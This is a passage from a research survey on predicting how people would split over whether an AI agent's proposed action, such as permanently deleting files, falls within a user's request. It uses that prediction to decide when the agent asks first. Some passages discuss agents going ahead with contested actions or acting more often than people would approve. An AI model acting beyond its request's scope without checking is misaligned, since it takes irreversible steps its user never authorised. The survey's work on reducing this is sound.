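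Koshy and colleagues found another problem with using disagreement alone. They simulated sending some social media comments to a panel instead of a single moderator, using a per-annotator model to choose the comments. Sending the comments with the highest predicted disagreement exposed more splits than random selection, but it did not make decisions more consistent with the majority view. When people are evenly divided, another opinion is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. Picking comments where the first moderator's decision differed from the predicted majority worked much better. The agent's own user can still settle an even split by replying, but the result supports comparing the planned action with *p* as well as considering the predicted disagreement.

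### How much disagreement the text reveals

This only helps if the input contains signs of disagreement. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tested for such signs in online comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity on three- or five-point scales. The researchers encoded each comment with a standard sentence encoder and gave the model no information about the annotators. One version predicted the variance of the ratings directly, and others predicted the full distribution of ratings, from which the researchers computed the variance. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance, which is 1 if both put the comments in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column is for a version trained with a loss that accounts for the distance between ratings.

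| Dataset | Ratings per comment (approx.) | Variance predicted directly | Variance from predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 4 | 0.389 | 0.393 |
| Hate speech | 11 | 0.424 | 0.454 |
| Toxicity | 5 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

The methods ranked comments about equally well, but direct prediction came closer to the actual variance on all three datasets. The models that predicted the full distribution were especially prone to predict some variance for comments on which all annotators agreed, which fits the bias that Raghu and colleagues describe.

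The correlations are moderate, but with so few ratings even a perfect predictor would not score close to 1. In the earlier example of 80 near-unanimous and 20 evenly split actions with three annotators each, predicting every true share exactly would give a correlation of only about 0.55 with the observed splits. People also find the task hard: crowdworkers asked by Koshy and colleagues to predict whether at least five of six others would agree about a Reddit comment were right 62% of the time, about as often as the model.

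A more serious problem for an agent is that the predictions clustered in the middle of the range. Zhang and Çöltekin used an index from 0 to 1 to measure how far annotators split between the two ends of the rating scale. For comments with an observed index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such comments were rare in the training data, that a few stray ratings may have inflated the index, and that some of the disagreement came from annotators' beliefs, which are not evident from the text.

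For yes-or-no votes, the same index equals twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it is 1 when annotators divide evenly and 0.4 when they split 80–20. If predictions about scope shrank by the same amount, even the most divisive actions would have a predicted split of 80–20, and an agent that asked only about near-even splits would never ask.

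## Predicting each annotator's answer separately

A direct model estimates how many annotators would approve an action, but not which ones. A per-annotator model estimates each annotator's probability *q* of approving, then averages these probabilities to predict the approval share *p*. If *q* for deleting a file is 0.9 for three annotators and 0.1 for two others, the predicted share is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58.

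Predicting each annotator's answer separately takes more data and computation, and so far it has not clearly produced better estimates of *p*. Its main advantage is that it gives some information about why people disagree, which affects how an agent should respond.

### One output per annotator

As Xu and Jurgens recount, statisticians were already modelling individual annotators in 1979. Their aim was to work out who made which mistakes and recover a single true label, so they treated disagreement as error. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept the individual answers instead. Their model works in four steps:

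1. An encoder that all annotators share turns a social media post into 768 numbers.
2. Each annotator has a separate small output layer, called a head, which turns those numbers into a probability that this person would call the post hate speech.
3. Training compares each head's output with that annotator's label and adds up the losses. An annotator who never saw the post contributes nothing to the sum.
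4. For a new post, every head gives a yes-or-no answer. The majority is the predicted label, and the variance of the answers is the predicted disagreement.

The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts, with about three labels per post from a group of 18 annotators. The shared model predicted the majority label slightly better than one trained on majority labels (an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3) and took only two minutes longer to train. Separate models for each annotator together took seven times as long to train as the shared model and scored only 53.5, presumably because each was trained on only one person's labels.

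The variance of the heads' answers matched the annotators' actual disagreement better than standard confidence measures did. But the researchers also trained a model to predict disagreement directly, and it did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47.

Heads also need a lot of labels. The 18 annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each. In a second dataset, of emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had never marked a given emotion as present. On the full dataset, the model with heads beat the majority-label model for only two of six emotions. Without those 29 annotators, it did better on four, although the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

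### One vector per annotator

*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) replaced the heads with annotator embeddings. Each annotator has a vector, or list of numbers, of the same length as the text's vector. The model adds the two vectors and passes the sum to a classifier that all annotators share. Training pulls together the vectors of people who gave the same label to the same text and pushes apart those of people who disagreed. It also penalizes large vectors, which stops the model from overfitting to a few labels.

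The table shows F1 scores for predicting individual annotators' answers. The majority-label model gives everyone the same answer.

| Dataset | Majority-label model | Head per annotator | Vector per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

On all three datasets, the heads did worse than a model that ignores the differences between annotators. Mokhberian and colleagues attribute this to annotators who had contributed few labels. The vectors did best, and they also tracked disagreement better than the heads on two of the datasets, but not on the irony dataset.

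If the annotator's vector is added to the text's vector and the shared classifier is a single linear layer, the annotator's vector raises or lowers that person's score by the same amount for every text. The model can then represent someone who is more lenient about everything, but not someone who is lenient about calendar changes and strict about deleting files. Separate heads can learn this difference if they have enough labels.

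### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a more flexible network that can learn how a particular annotator reacts to particular content. The network combines a vector for the text, a vector for the annotator, and vectors for groups the annotator belongs to, such as gender and political affiliation. The dataset had 107,620 comments, each with five toxicity ratings from 0 to 4. Each of the 17,280 annotators had rated at least 20 comments.

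When predicting individual ratings of new comments, a standard model was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding demographic group information reduced the average error to 0.81, and adding the individual annotators reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing the individual rather than the group.

The person using the system chooses a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit this description, predicts their ratings and reports the median jury's verdict. When moderators of online communities designed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. A developer could use the same method to make the predicted approval share reflect an agent's actual users, even if most of the annotators were students. A direct model trained only on pooled votes could not do this without retraining.

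Gordon and colleagues also tested the predictions on 550 groups of ten annotators who had rated the same comment. The average of the ten predicted ratings was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. They explain that the result depended heavily on who the ten people were, and only their model had this information.

An agent would probably gain less. Suppose half of a population always approves an action and the other half always rejects it. The approval share in a random group of ten will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average. A per-annotator model can predict this difference because it is told who is in the group. But the agent needs the share in the whole population, which is 50% whichever ten people vote.

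### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition in which 15 teams predicted disagreement on four datasets:

- **Irony:** 18,778 social media replies in nine languages, with yes-or-no labels. There were 506 annotators, and each reply had about five labels.
- **Sarcasm:** 7,036 replies in imagined conversations, which 872 annotators rated from 1 to 6.
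- **Paraphrase:** 500 pairs of questions, which the same four annotators rated from −5 to 5 for how closely they matched in meaning.
- **Inference:** 500 pairs of texts, for which four annotators judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.

Task A was to predict the proportions of the labels for each item, and Task B was to predict each annotator's answer. For irony and inference, the organizers scored Task A by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and observed proportions. For the rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. They scored Task B by the proportion of wrong answers for irony and inference, and by the average error as a fraction of the scale's range for the rating scales. Lower scores are better on both tasks.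 The baseline always predicts the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data.

| Dataset | Task A: overall winner | Task A: best team | Task A: baseline | Task B: overall winner | Task B: best team | Task B: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | 1.200 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.119 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
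| Inference | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.270 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The irony data are the most similar to votes about scope, because the labels are yes or no and many people each labelled a small part. With two labels, the Manhattan distance is twice the error in the predicted share, so the winner's predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Some of this error is unavoidable when the model doesn't know how particular people will vote. If a population is evenly divided, the share among five random annotators will differ from 50% by about 19 points on average.

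Predicting each annotator's answer was harder. The winner got 71.1% of the irony answers right, compared with 68.4% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than the baseline on this task. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made it difficult.

All three top-ranked systems calculated their Task A proportions from predictions about individual annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding annotators improves the predicted proportions, but models that predicted proportions directly did just as well on some datasets. The team PromotionGo entered only Task A for irony, used no information about annotators, and scored 0.428, a statistical tie with the winner. Another team that predicted proportions directly tied for first on inference. Neither team could rank highly overall,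 because the organizers gave teams the score of random guessing on each dataset they skipped.

*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports a similar result for labeling the logical connection between two passages. A model with annotator embeddings predicted the proportion of annotators choosing each label better than a model that predicted those proportions directly, but only for the broadest categories. It performed poorly for annotators who were inconsistent on difficult cases.

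### Prompting with past labels

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the overall winner, Opt-ICL, which is built from a language model with 12 billion parameters. It puts information about each annotator in the prompt instead of using a separate head or vector for each one. The prompt describes the task, lists the annotator's demographic details, shows as many of their past labels as fit (about 16 for irony and 35 for paraphrase), and ends with the new item. For each annotator, the system reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible label. For irony, it then averages these probabilities across annotators.

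Sorensen and Choi then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives the Task B errors.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographic details | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Only one past label | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |

Past labels mattered much more than demographics, which made a small but significant difference only for irony. The paraphrase prompts also included the annotator's ID, so in principle the model could have learned each person's habits during training. It still did much worse without the examples in the prompt.

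Sorensen and Choi first trained the model on more than 40 other datasets, a step they call Spectrum Tuning, and then on the competition's data. Without training on the competition data, the irony error rose to 0.316, the same as the baseline. A developer using this method for scope would therefore probably need many scope labels for training, as well as a few examples from each annotator.

The method is also slow. The irony test set took 23.5 hours on one processor, or about 4.5 seconds per prediction. At that speed, predicting the answers of 100 annotators would take seven and a half minutes for every action the agent proposed. Sorensen and Choi did little to optimize the speed, and reusing the repeated parts of the prompts would help.

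*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) came second by showing existing language models ten past labels from each annotator. The models picked up personal habits well. For example, they predicted 0 often for a paraphrase annotator who often gave that score, but not for two annotators who rarely did. However, they often predicted agreement on items that looked simple but had divided annotators. In one case, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and gets the reply "How old are you?" Most annotators thought the reply was ironic, though the wording doesn't make that obvious.

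### Splitting disagreement into two parts

Even if a per-annotator model predicts *p* no better than a direct model, it can help explain the disagreement. Raghu and colleagues' formula for actions that look alike to a model also holds for annotators, with *p* as the mean of their values of *q*:

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*p* − mean of *q*²) + (mean of *q*² − *p*²) = mean of *q*(1 − *q*) + variance of *q*.

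The mean of *q*(1 − *q*) measures how undecided individual annotators are. The variance of *q* measures how much they differ from one another. Two groups with the same approval share can be very different in this respect:

| Annotators' values of *q* | *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | Mean of *q*(1 − *q*) | Variance of *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.2436 | 0.09 | 0.1536 |
| 0.58 for all five | 0.58 | 0.2436 | 0.2436 | 0 |

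In the group with values of 0.9 and 0.1, people have fairly firm but opposing views, so the agent's decision depends on which view the user holds. If the agent has seen the user refuse similar actions, it should expect another refusal. If it has no such history, it may learn from one question how to handle a whole class of actions.

If all five predictions are 0.58, the user's type is irrelevant, because the request is unclear to everyone. The agent should check whether more context would resolve the uncertainty and, if not, ask about this particular action. It may not learn much from the answer about the next action, since the same user might have decided differently on another day.

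The variance has this meaning only if *q* varies between people. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), *q* varies between plausible models, so the variance measures uncertainty about which model is right.

Rounding each *q* to a yes or a no before counting can hide disagreement. Five annotators at 0.58 become five approvals, and the predicted disagreement is zero. Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues calculate variance from rounded answers. Ignatev and colleagues take a single answer per annotator, which may be one reason their models predicted unanimity too often.

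### Telling the two parts apart

A model that cannot distinguish between the annotators may predict 0.58 for all five people when each person's true value is either 0.9 or 0.1. Its predictions would give the right *p* but wrongly imply that everyone is undecided. In general, the less information a model has about individuals, the more it will underestimate the differences between them.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no method can separate the two parts from anonymous single votes. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) also notes that one score per person and item mixes a person's own inconsistency with differences between people. Lail can leave them mixed because Lail's aim is to decide where more expert labels would help, and more labels reduce neither. An agent has to separate them to decide what to ask and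 how broadly to apply the answer.

The solution is to ask some people the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers depends only on the lasting differences between people. In this report's notation, the gap is twice the variance of *q*. With *q* values of 0.9 and 0.1, two random people disagree 48.7% of the time and one person changes their answer 18% of the time, so the gap is 30.7 points, twice the variance of 0.1536.

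In DelegationBench, two annotators agreed 66% of the time, and a single annotator gave the same answer to a reworded scenario 83% of the time. Taken at face value, these rates imply that roughly half of the disagreement about agent actions came from lasting differences between the three student annotators and half from their own inconsistency. This much inconsistency is not unusual. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time.

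The share of disagreement that comes from annotators' stable habits varies between tasks. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed the inference dataset from the competition and found that much of the disagreement came from these habits. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), differences between annotators explained only about 1% of the variance in scores, while differences between questions explained about a third. A per-annotator model would have learned little from how lenient each annotator was overall. But most of the variance was due to neither, and some of it could reflect annotators who are strict about some questions and lenient about others.

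Lasting differences are also difficult to learn for annotators who often disagree with others, who matter most for predicting disagreement. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested 15 methods on 46 datasets and found that predictions were worse for these annotators. The number of labels a person had contributed made no significant difference. This does not contradict Sorensen and Choi's result, because the study compared different annotators and did not test removing labels from one annotator. If models predict answers for dissenters that are too similar to everyone else's, they will underestimate disagreement, and an agent may go ahead with actions that a substantial minority would reject.

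### What data an agent would need

No published dataset of agent actions seems large enough to train a per-annotator model. A model trained on DelegationBench, for example, could learn only the labeling habits of three students.

A suitable dataset would link each vote to an anonymous annotator code, and each person would need to label a varied set of actions. Separate heads would probably need thousands of labels per person, which is unrealistic. Jury learning worked with as few as 20 labels per person, and prompting worked with 10 to 35. For example, 500 annotators who each judged 40 actions would produce 20,000 votes, or ten votes on each of 2,000 actions. This dataset would be about a fifth the size of the irony dataset.

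Some of the 40 actions should divide people, because an action everyone approves doesn't show how one person differs from another. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model given a few labels per person on highly controversial texts beat one that ignored individual differences. The set should also cover several kinds of action, such as deleting files, sending messages and spending money, so the model can learn when someone is strict about only one of them.

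Each annotator should judge a few actions again some weeks later. Four repeats per person would add 2,000 votes, enough to estimate how often people contradict themselves to within about two percentage points. Measuring this for a single action would take far more votes per action. In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single votes per question and up to 64 repeated pairs. It therefore makes more sense to estimate the two parts for whole categories of actions.

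Annotators should also be able to answer "I can't tell". Saravanan and colleagues show that if people must choose yes or no, those who have no answer look the same as those who answer inconsistently. They recommend asking for more information when many people cannot answer, and averaging the answers when people are inconsistent. For an agent, many "I can't tell" answers would be a much better reason to interrupt the user than votes that change from one week to the next.

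Finally, actions take longer to describe than tweets. Sorensen and Choi's prompts held 3,000 tokens (word fragments), enough for about 16 short exchanges from social media. If each past action came with 500 tokens of instructions and context, at most five would fit, so the system would need longer prompts or a short summary of each action. Summaries would take less compute than longer prompts, but they could leave out the detail that made an annotator object.

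## Asking a language model how people would split

The predictors described so far all learn from votes, and few votes about scope exist. A general language model might not need any, because its training text includes a great deal about what assistants, colleagues and friends may do without asking. A developer could describe the Downloads folder to the model and ask how many people would accept the permanent deletion.

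### Three ways to get a number

A developer can get a predicted approval share *q* from a language model in three ways. The developer can ask for the proportion directly, and the model might answer 0.55. The developer can also ask the same yes-or-no question ten times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count the yeses. Or the developer can ask once and use the model's confidence in its answer, either as the model states it or as the probability it assigns to the word "yes".

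The last two numbers may be unrelated to how people differ. A model that correctly predicts that 60% of people would approve should answer "yes" all ten times when asked what most people would say.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues compared asking a model to state the proportions with asking it for an answer repeatedly. Each item in their five datasets had at least four annotators. One dataset covers hate speech, and three cover whether a Reddit comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The fifth, HelpSteer2, records which of two chatbot replies people found more helpful. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The prompts included the annotation guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree.

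The study uses two main measures. Variance correlation is the Pearson correlation, across items, between the true disagreement *p*(1 − *p*) and the predicted disagreement *q*(1 − *q*). Distributional alignment is the average of |*p* − *q*|, so lower is better despite the name. An agent needs both, because disagreement alone does not show which side the majority favors.

Stated proportions gave the higher variance correlation in 95.0% of 120 matched comparisons, and the smaller average gap in 92.5%. Repeated answers were usually better at identifying the majority label. The wording of the prompts probably explains part of this. For repeated answers, the prompt asked which label most annotators would choose, a question that has one right answer even when annotators are divided.

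Asking for the model's own label doesn't seem to make the method work. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The rank correlation between the entropy of a model's answers and that of the annotators' labels was between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.471 for a small encoder trained on the same kind of data. More randomness didn't help GPT-5.4-mini, whose correlation was 0.216 at the lowest setting and 0.209 at the highest. The models matched people best on emotions such as gratitude, which usually comes with words like "thanks", and poorly on emotions such as approval, which readers have to infer from context. Judging scope also depends heavily on context.

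### How good the stated proportions are

Ni and colleagues also trained two small encoders to predict *p*, using 2,000 labelled items per dataset (1,250 for HelpSteer2). The table compares the better encoder with the best language model that stated a proportion. The correlations come from 1,000 random items per dataset, and the gaps from 200 contested items, on which a third to a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority.

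| Dataset | Correlation: language model | Correlation: encoder | Gap on contested items: language model | Gap on contested items: encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.230 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.461 | 0.554 | 0.170 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.274 | 0.336 | 0.178 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.444 | 0.530 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.183 | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.138 |

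The encoders had the higher correlation on four of the five datasets, although they are far smaller than most of the language models. Training on a few thousand labelled items helped more than using a larger model. The comparison also favours the language models, since each of their figures is the best of several sizes and prompts.

The chatbot preferences are the dataset most similar to judgments of an agent, because annotators assessed how well an assistant had served a user. No method did well on them. A correlation of 0.230 means the predictions account for about 5% of the variation in observed disagreement. Some of the remaining variation is noise from small panels, but an agent that relied on such predictions would often ask about the wrong actions.

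A program could get a small gap on contested items by answering 0.5 every time. On these items *p* always lies between one third and two thirds, so the program would never be off by more than 0.167. The best language models did worse than that on three of the five datasets. The encoder's small gap on chatbot preferences probably also comes from answers near 0.5, since its predictions barely distinguished disputed comparisons from clear ones (correlation 0.020).

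Adding five example items with their true proportions to the prompt improved the predictions for hate speech, but increased the average gap for chatbot preferences in every comparison on the random items. Larger models usually did better, though size helped them predict the majority label more than it helped them predict disagreement.

### Why reasoning models did worse

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Ni and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which learned this way, and four smaller models that learned to imitate it. They compared each with an ordinary chat model built on the same base model.

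On the contested items, the reasoning models had the smaller gap in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ordinary chat models did better in 70% of comparisons when the prompt told them to reason step by step first, so reasoning itself does not obviously explain the reasoning models' weaker results.

On the random items, the reasoning models had the higher variance correlation in 40% of comparisons but the smaller average gap in 62%. Their main weakness was therefore predicting extreme proportions when people were divided. This is the more dangerous mistake for an agent, because the agent would go ahead with a contested action as if nearly everyone approved.

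To find out why, Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the annotation guideline and assumed everyone would apply it the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. One post, for example, mocked "the left" for its response to a Supreme Court retirement but contained no slurs or profanity. In such cases, R1 typically predicted that no annotator would call the post hateful. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong, encourages this tendency. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small sample of items chosen because the two models differed.

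A similar habit would be harmful when a model judges whether an action is within the scope of a request. The model might reason that everyone would approve of a deletion because the user said "clean up" and deleting is a way of cleaning up.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separated the effect of the written reasoning from that of the model. They took the reasoning one model had produced about a pair of sentences, gave it to another model, and recorded the probability the second model assigned to each answer. Each pair had labels from 100 people. On one set of pairs, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 8.7% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the human labels, while the choice of model explained 83.3%.

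Reasoning brought the probabilities slightly closer to the human labels in nearly every case, sometimes even when accuracy fell. These results are compatible with Ni and colleagues' findings, because Chen and colleagues tested only reasoning models, before and after they reasoned, and read probabilities instead of stated proportions. But if the model matters so much more than the reasoning text, telling an agent to think harder about who might object will probably help only modestly.

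The newest models Ni and colleagues compared were DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so their results may not apply to newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5. Inoshita and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, but only small ones, and they collected repeated answers instead of asking the models for proportions.

### Confidence about the majority answer

A model can be perfectly calibrated about the majority answer and still miss every disagreement. Suppose 60% of people consider each of 100 actions within scope. A model that predicts "within scope" for all 100 with 100% confidence matches the majority every time, so its calibration error is zero. An agent that asked only when this confidence was low would never ask, even though 40% of people object to each action.

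Ni and colleagues use a similar example to reconcile their results with the earlier finding that reasoning models are better at expressing confidence in their own answers. That confidence is about whether the model has picked the right answer, not how large the majority is. As models get better at recognizing the majority view, their confidence should rise even on actions that divide people 60 to 40, and it will become a worse guide to when an agent should ask.

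Letting the model decline to choose may recover some of the lost information. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models legal questions that three people had answered, with "hard to say" as one of the options. The models chose this option more often on questions where the three people disagreed. An agent could have a similar option when judging an action, although "hard to say" gives no proportion to compare with a threshold.

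### Training a model to match proportions

Chat models are poor at representing a range of answers, partly because training them to follow instructions and give good answers teaches them to concentrate on one response. Before that stage, a pretrained model has learned only to predict text. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, measured the effect on seven datasets of opinions, reviews and random draws, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The instruction-trained version of a model was further from the true distribution than the pretrained version in 20 of 21 comparisons.

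Spectrum Tuning, which the winning team in the LeWiDi competition also used, starts from the pretrained model. Its training data covers more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as survey responses and individual people's ratings. Each training example contains a task description, then several question-answer pairs in random order, often from the same person. The model trains on the data once, with the loss computed only on the answers.

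The language model learns to predict proportions from the first answer in each example, because nothing before that answer indicates who or what gave it. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image classifiers learned proportions from single votes in the same way. The language model learns from the later answers to adjust its predictions to the particular person or source.

The researchers tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on datasets from sources not used in training. Averaged over models and datasets, the divergence was 0.228 for the instruction-trained models, 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Spectrum Tuning beat the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. It also gave the best calibration in 9 of 15 tests. With the same number of training examples, the divergence was 0.111 after training on tasks with a single correct answer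 and 0.086 after training on the varied tasks.

Most of the improvement over chat models therefore comes from starting with the pretrained model. Spectrum Tuning brought little or no further gain on the two datasets with two possible answers, which have the same form as a scope label. It did make the models easier to use, by raising the share of probability they put on valid answers from about half to more than 90%.

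A developer would probably run a model like this as a separate predictor alongside the agent, because the tuned models are generally worse than instruction-trained ones at ordinary tasks. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that agents could act when they are confident about a user's preference and ask when they are less confident, but they did not test this. None of the seven datasets covers an agent's actions, and the LeWiDi results on irony suggest that a developer would still need scope labels.

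### Whether models disagree where people do

If one model's repeated answers are a weak guide, a developer could check whether several models agree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on 14 classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text concerns gun control. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled the same 100 texts per task, following the same written instructions.

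The models disagreed with each other much more often on texts that divided the researchers. In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, the chance that two randomly drawn models gave different labels was 7.5% on texts with unanimous human labels and 25.0% on the others. In the remaining seven tasks, the figures were 8.5% and 23.9%. But an 11-to-2 vote among the models would produce a figure of roughly 25%, so the models must have largely agreed on many of the texts that split the researchers.

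An agent has to infer in the other direction, from disagreement among models to disagreement among people. Nakamura and colleagues also tested this, with 165 crowdworkers. For each task, they chose the ten texts with the most agreement among models and the ten with the least. Two crowdworkers were 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on the second group. Choosing the extremes makes this difference larger than it would be on ordinary texts. Repeated runs of a single model also helped predict disagreement among people, though how much depended on the model. Most models were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on texts that divided people.

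Much of the shared disagreement came from unclear instructions. When the researchers added explicit rules for mixed cases to one task's instructions, their agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. Models may therefore be good at detecting vague rules but not differences in what people want.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a reason to distrust agreement among models. It compared five model judges with three people who scored the same answers. On the quality of answers to questions about culture, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high. Models can agree with each other but not with people, so an agent could mistake agreement among models for a consensus among users.

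Using copies of one model makes this problem worse. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, trained several copies of a classifier on majority labels, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. The entropy of the average correlated at about 0.2 with the entropy of the annotators' labels for emotions and film reviews, and less for hate speech. All the copies learn the majority answer, so there is little reason to expect their predictions to differ where annotators disagreed. Training a single classifier on soft labels gave correlations between 0.290 and 0.375.

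For decisions about agents, Pochampally found that disagreement among models did not predict where the DelegationBench annotators disagreed. Agreement across the ten models was 0.789 on scenarios where the annotators split two to one and 0.788 where they were unanimous. With only three annotators, some of these splits are due to chance, which would obscure any real difference. But the scope pairs suggest another cause, since the models were far stricter than the annotators about actions the request did not cover. If all the models apply the same strict standard, comparing them can't show where people's standards differ.

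### Predictions about agent actions

Pochampally also compared the models' answers directly with the annotators' votes, which is the nearest thing to a test of predicted disagreement about scope. The measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. For each possible response to a scenario, it squares the difference between the response's share of the model's five answers and its share of the annotators' votes. It then adds up the squares for each scenario and averages the totals over all scenarios.

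Across all four responses, the models scored between 0.336 and 0.648. Always guessing the overall vote shares, without reading the scenarios, would score about 0.38 and beat nine of the ten models, but it requires knowing how the annotators voted overall. On the simpler question of whether to act or hold back, the table shows that a guess made without that knowledge beats six of the models.

| Predictor | Brier score, act or hold back | How much more often it acts than the annotators would |
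|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.292 | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.337 | +3.2 points |
| Guessing 50% every time | 0.349 | +5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.417 | +10.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.484 | +12.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.561 | +20.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.601 | +20.4 points |

Guessing 50% every time beats eight of the ten models. A predictor that knew the true approval share of every action would score about 0.08, because three votes rarely match the true share exactly.

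The models score badly largely because they tend to give the same answer in every run. If one of three annotators would act and the model acts in all five runs, the score for that scenario is 2 × (2/3)² = 0.89, while a guess of 50% scores 2 × (1/6)² = 0.06. How often a model acted still correlated with how the annotators voted, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.64, so a developer with some human labels could use them to rescale the model's answers. Without rescaling, most of the models would lead an agent to ask too rarely, because nine of the ten acted more often than the annotators.

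These scores come from repeatedly asking the models whether to act. Pochampally did not ask them what proportion of people would approve, and Ni and colleagues' results suggest that asking this would work better. Testing it on the published votes would be inexpensive.

The wording of the prompt would still matter. Pochampally gave each model 48 of the scenarios in five formats meant to be equivalent, including a shorter version, one written like a company policy and one without fixed options. Changing the format changed how often a model chose to act by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, 30.0 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. The policy-style wording caused the largest change for eight of the ten models.

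Varying the order of the four options from run to run improved every model's Brier score, by between 0.002 and 0.248. Part of the gain may come from more varied answers, which the score penalizes less when people are divided. The change is easy to make, but the predictions still depend on how the prompt is worded. If an agent asks whenever the predicted approval share falls below 0.8, rewording the prompt could make it act when it would otherwise have asked, so a developer would have to choose the threshold using the exact prompt and model the agent will use.

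## Whether the predictions hold for unseen actions

A predictor of disagreement is useful to an agent only if it works on actions nobody has labelled. Researchers tested most of the trained predictors described so far on held-out items from the same source as the training items, labelled by the same pool of annotators answering the same question. This test is easier than real use, where the source, the annotators or the question will often be different.

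Suppose a developer trains a predictor on students' votes about what an agent may do with files and calendars. Five things could be new when the agent starts to use it:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The case | The user asks the agent to tidy a Documents folder instead of a Downloads folder |
| The domain | The agent reschedules a grocery delivery instead of a meeting |
| The annotators | The agent's users are accountants, not students |
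| The meaning of the label | A company writes a policy, and "allowed" now means "allowed by the policy" |
| The tool or type of action | The agent proposes to replace the password of a live system |

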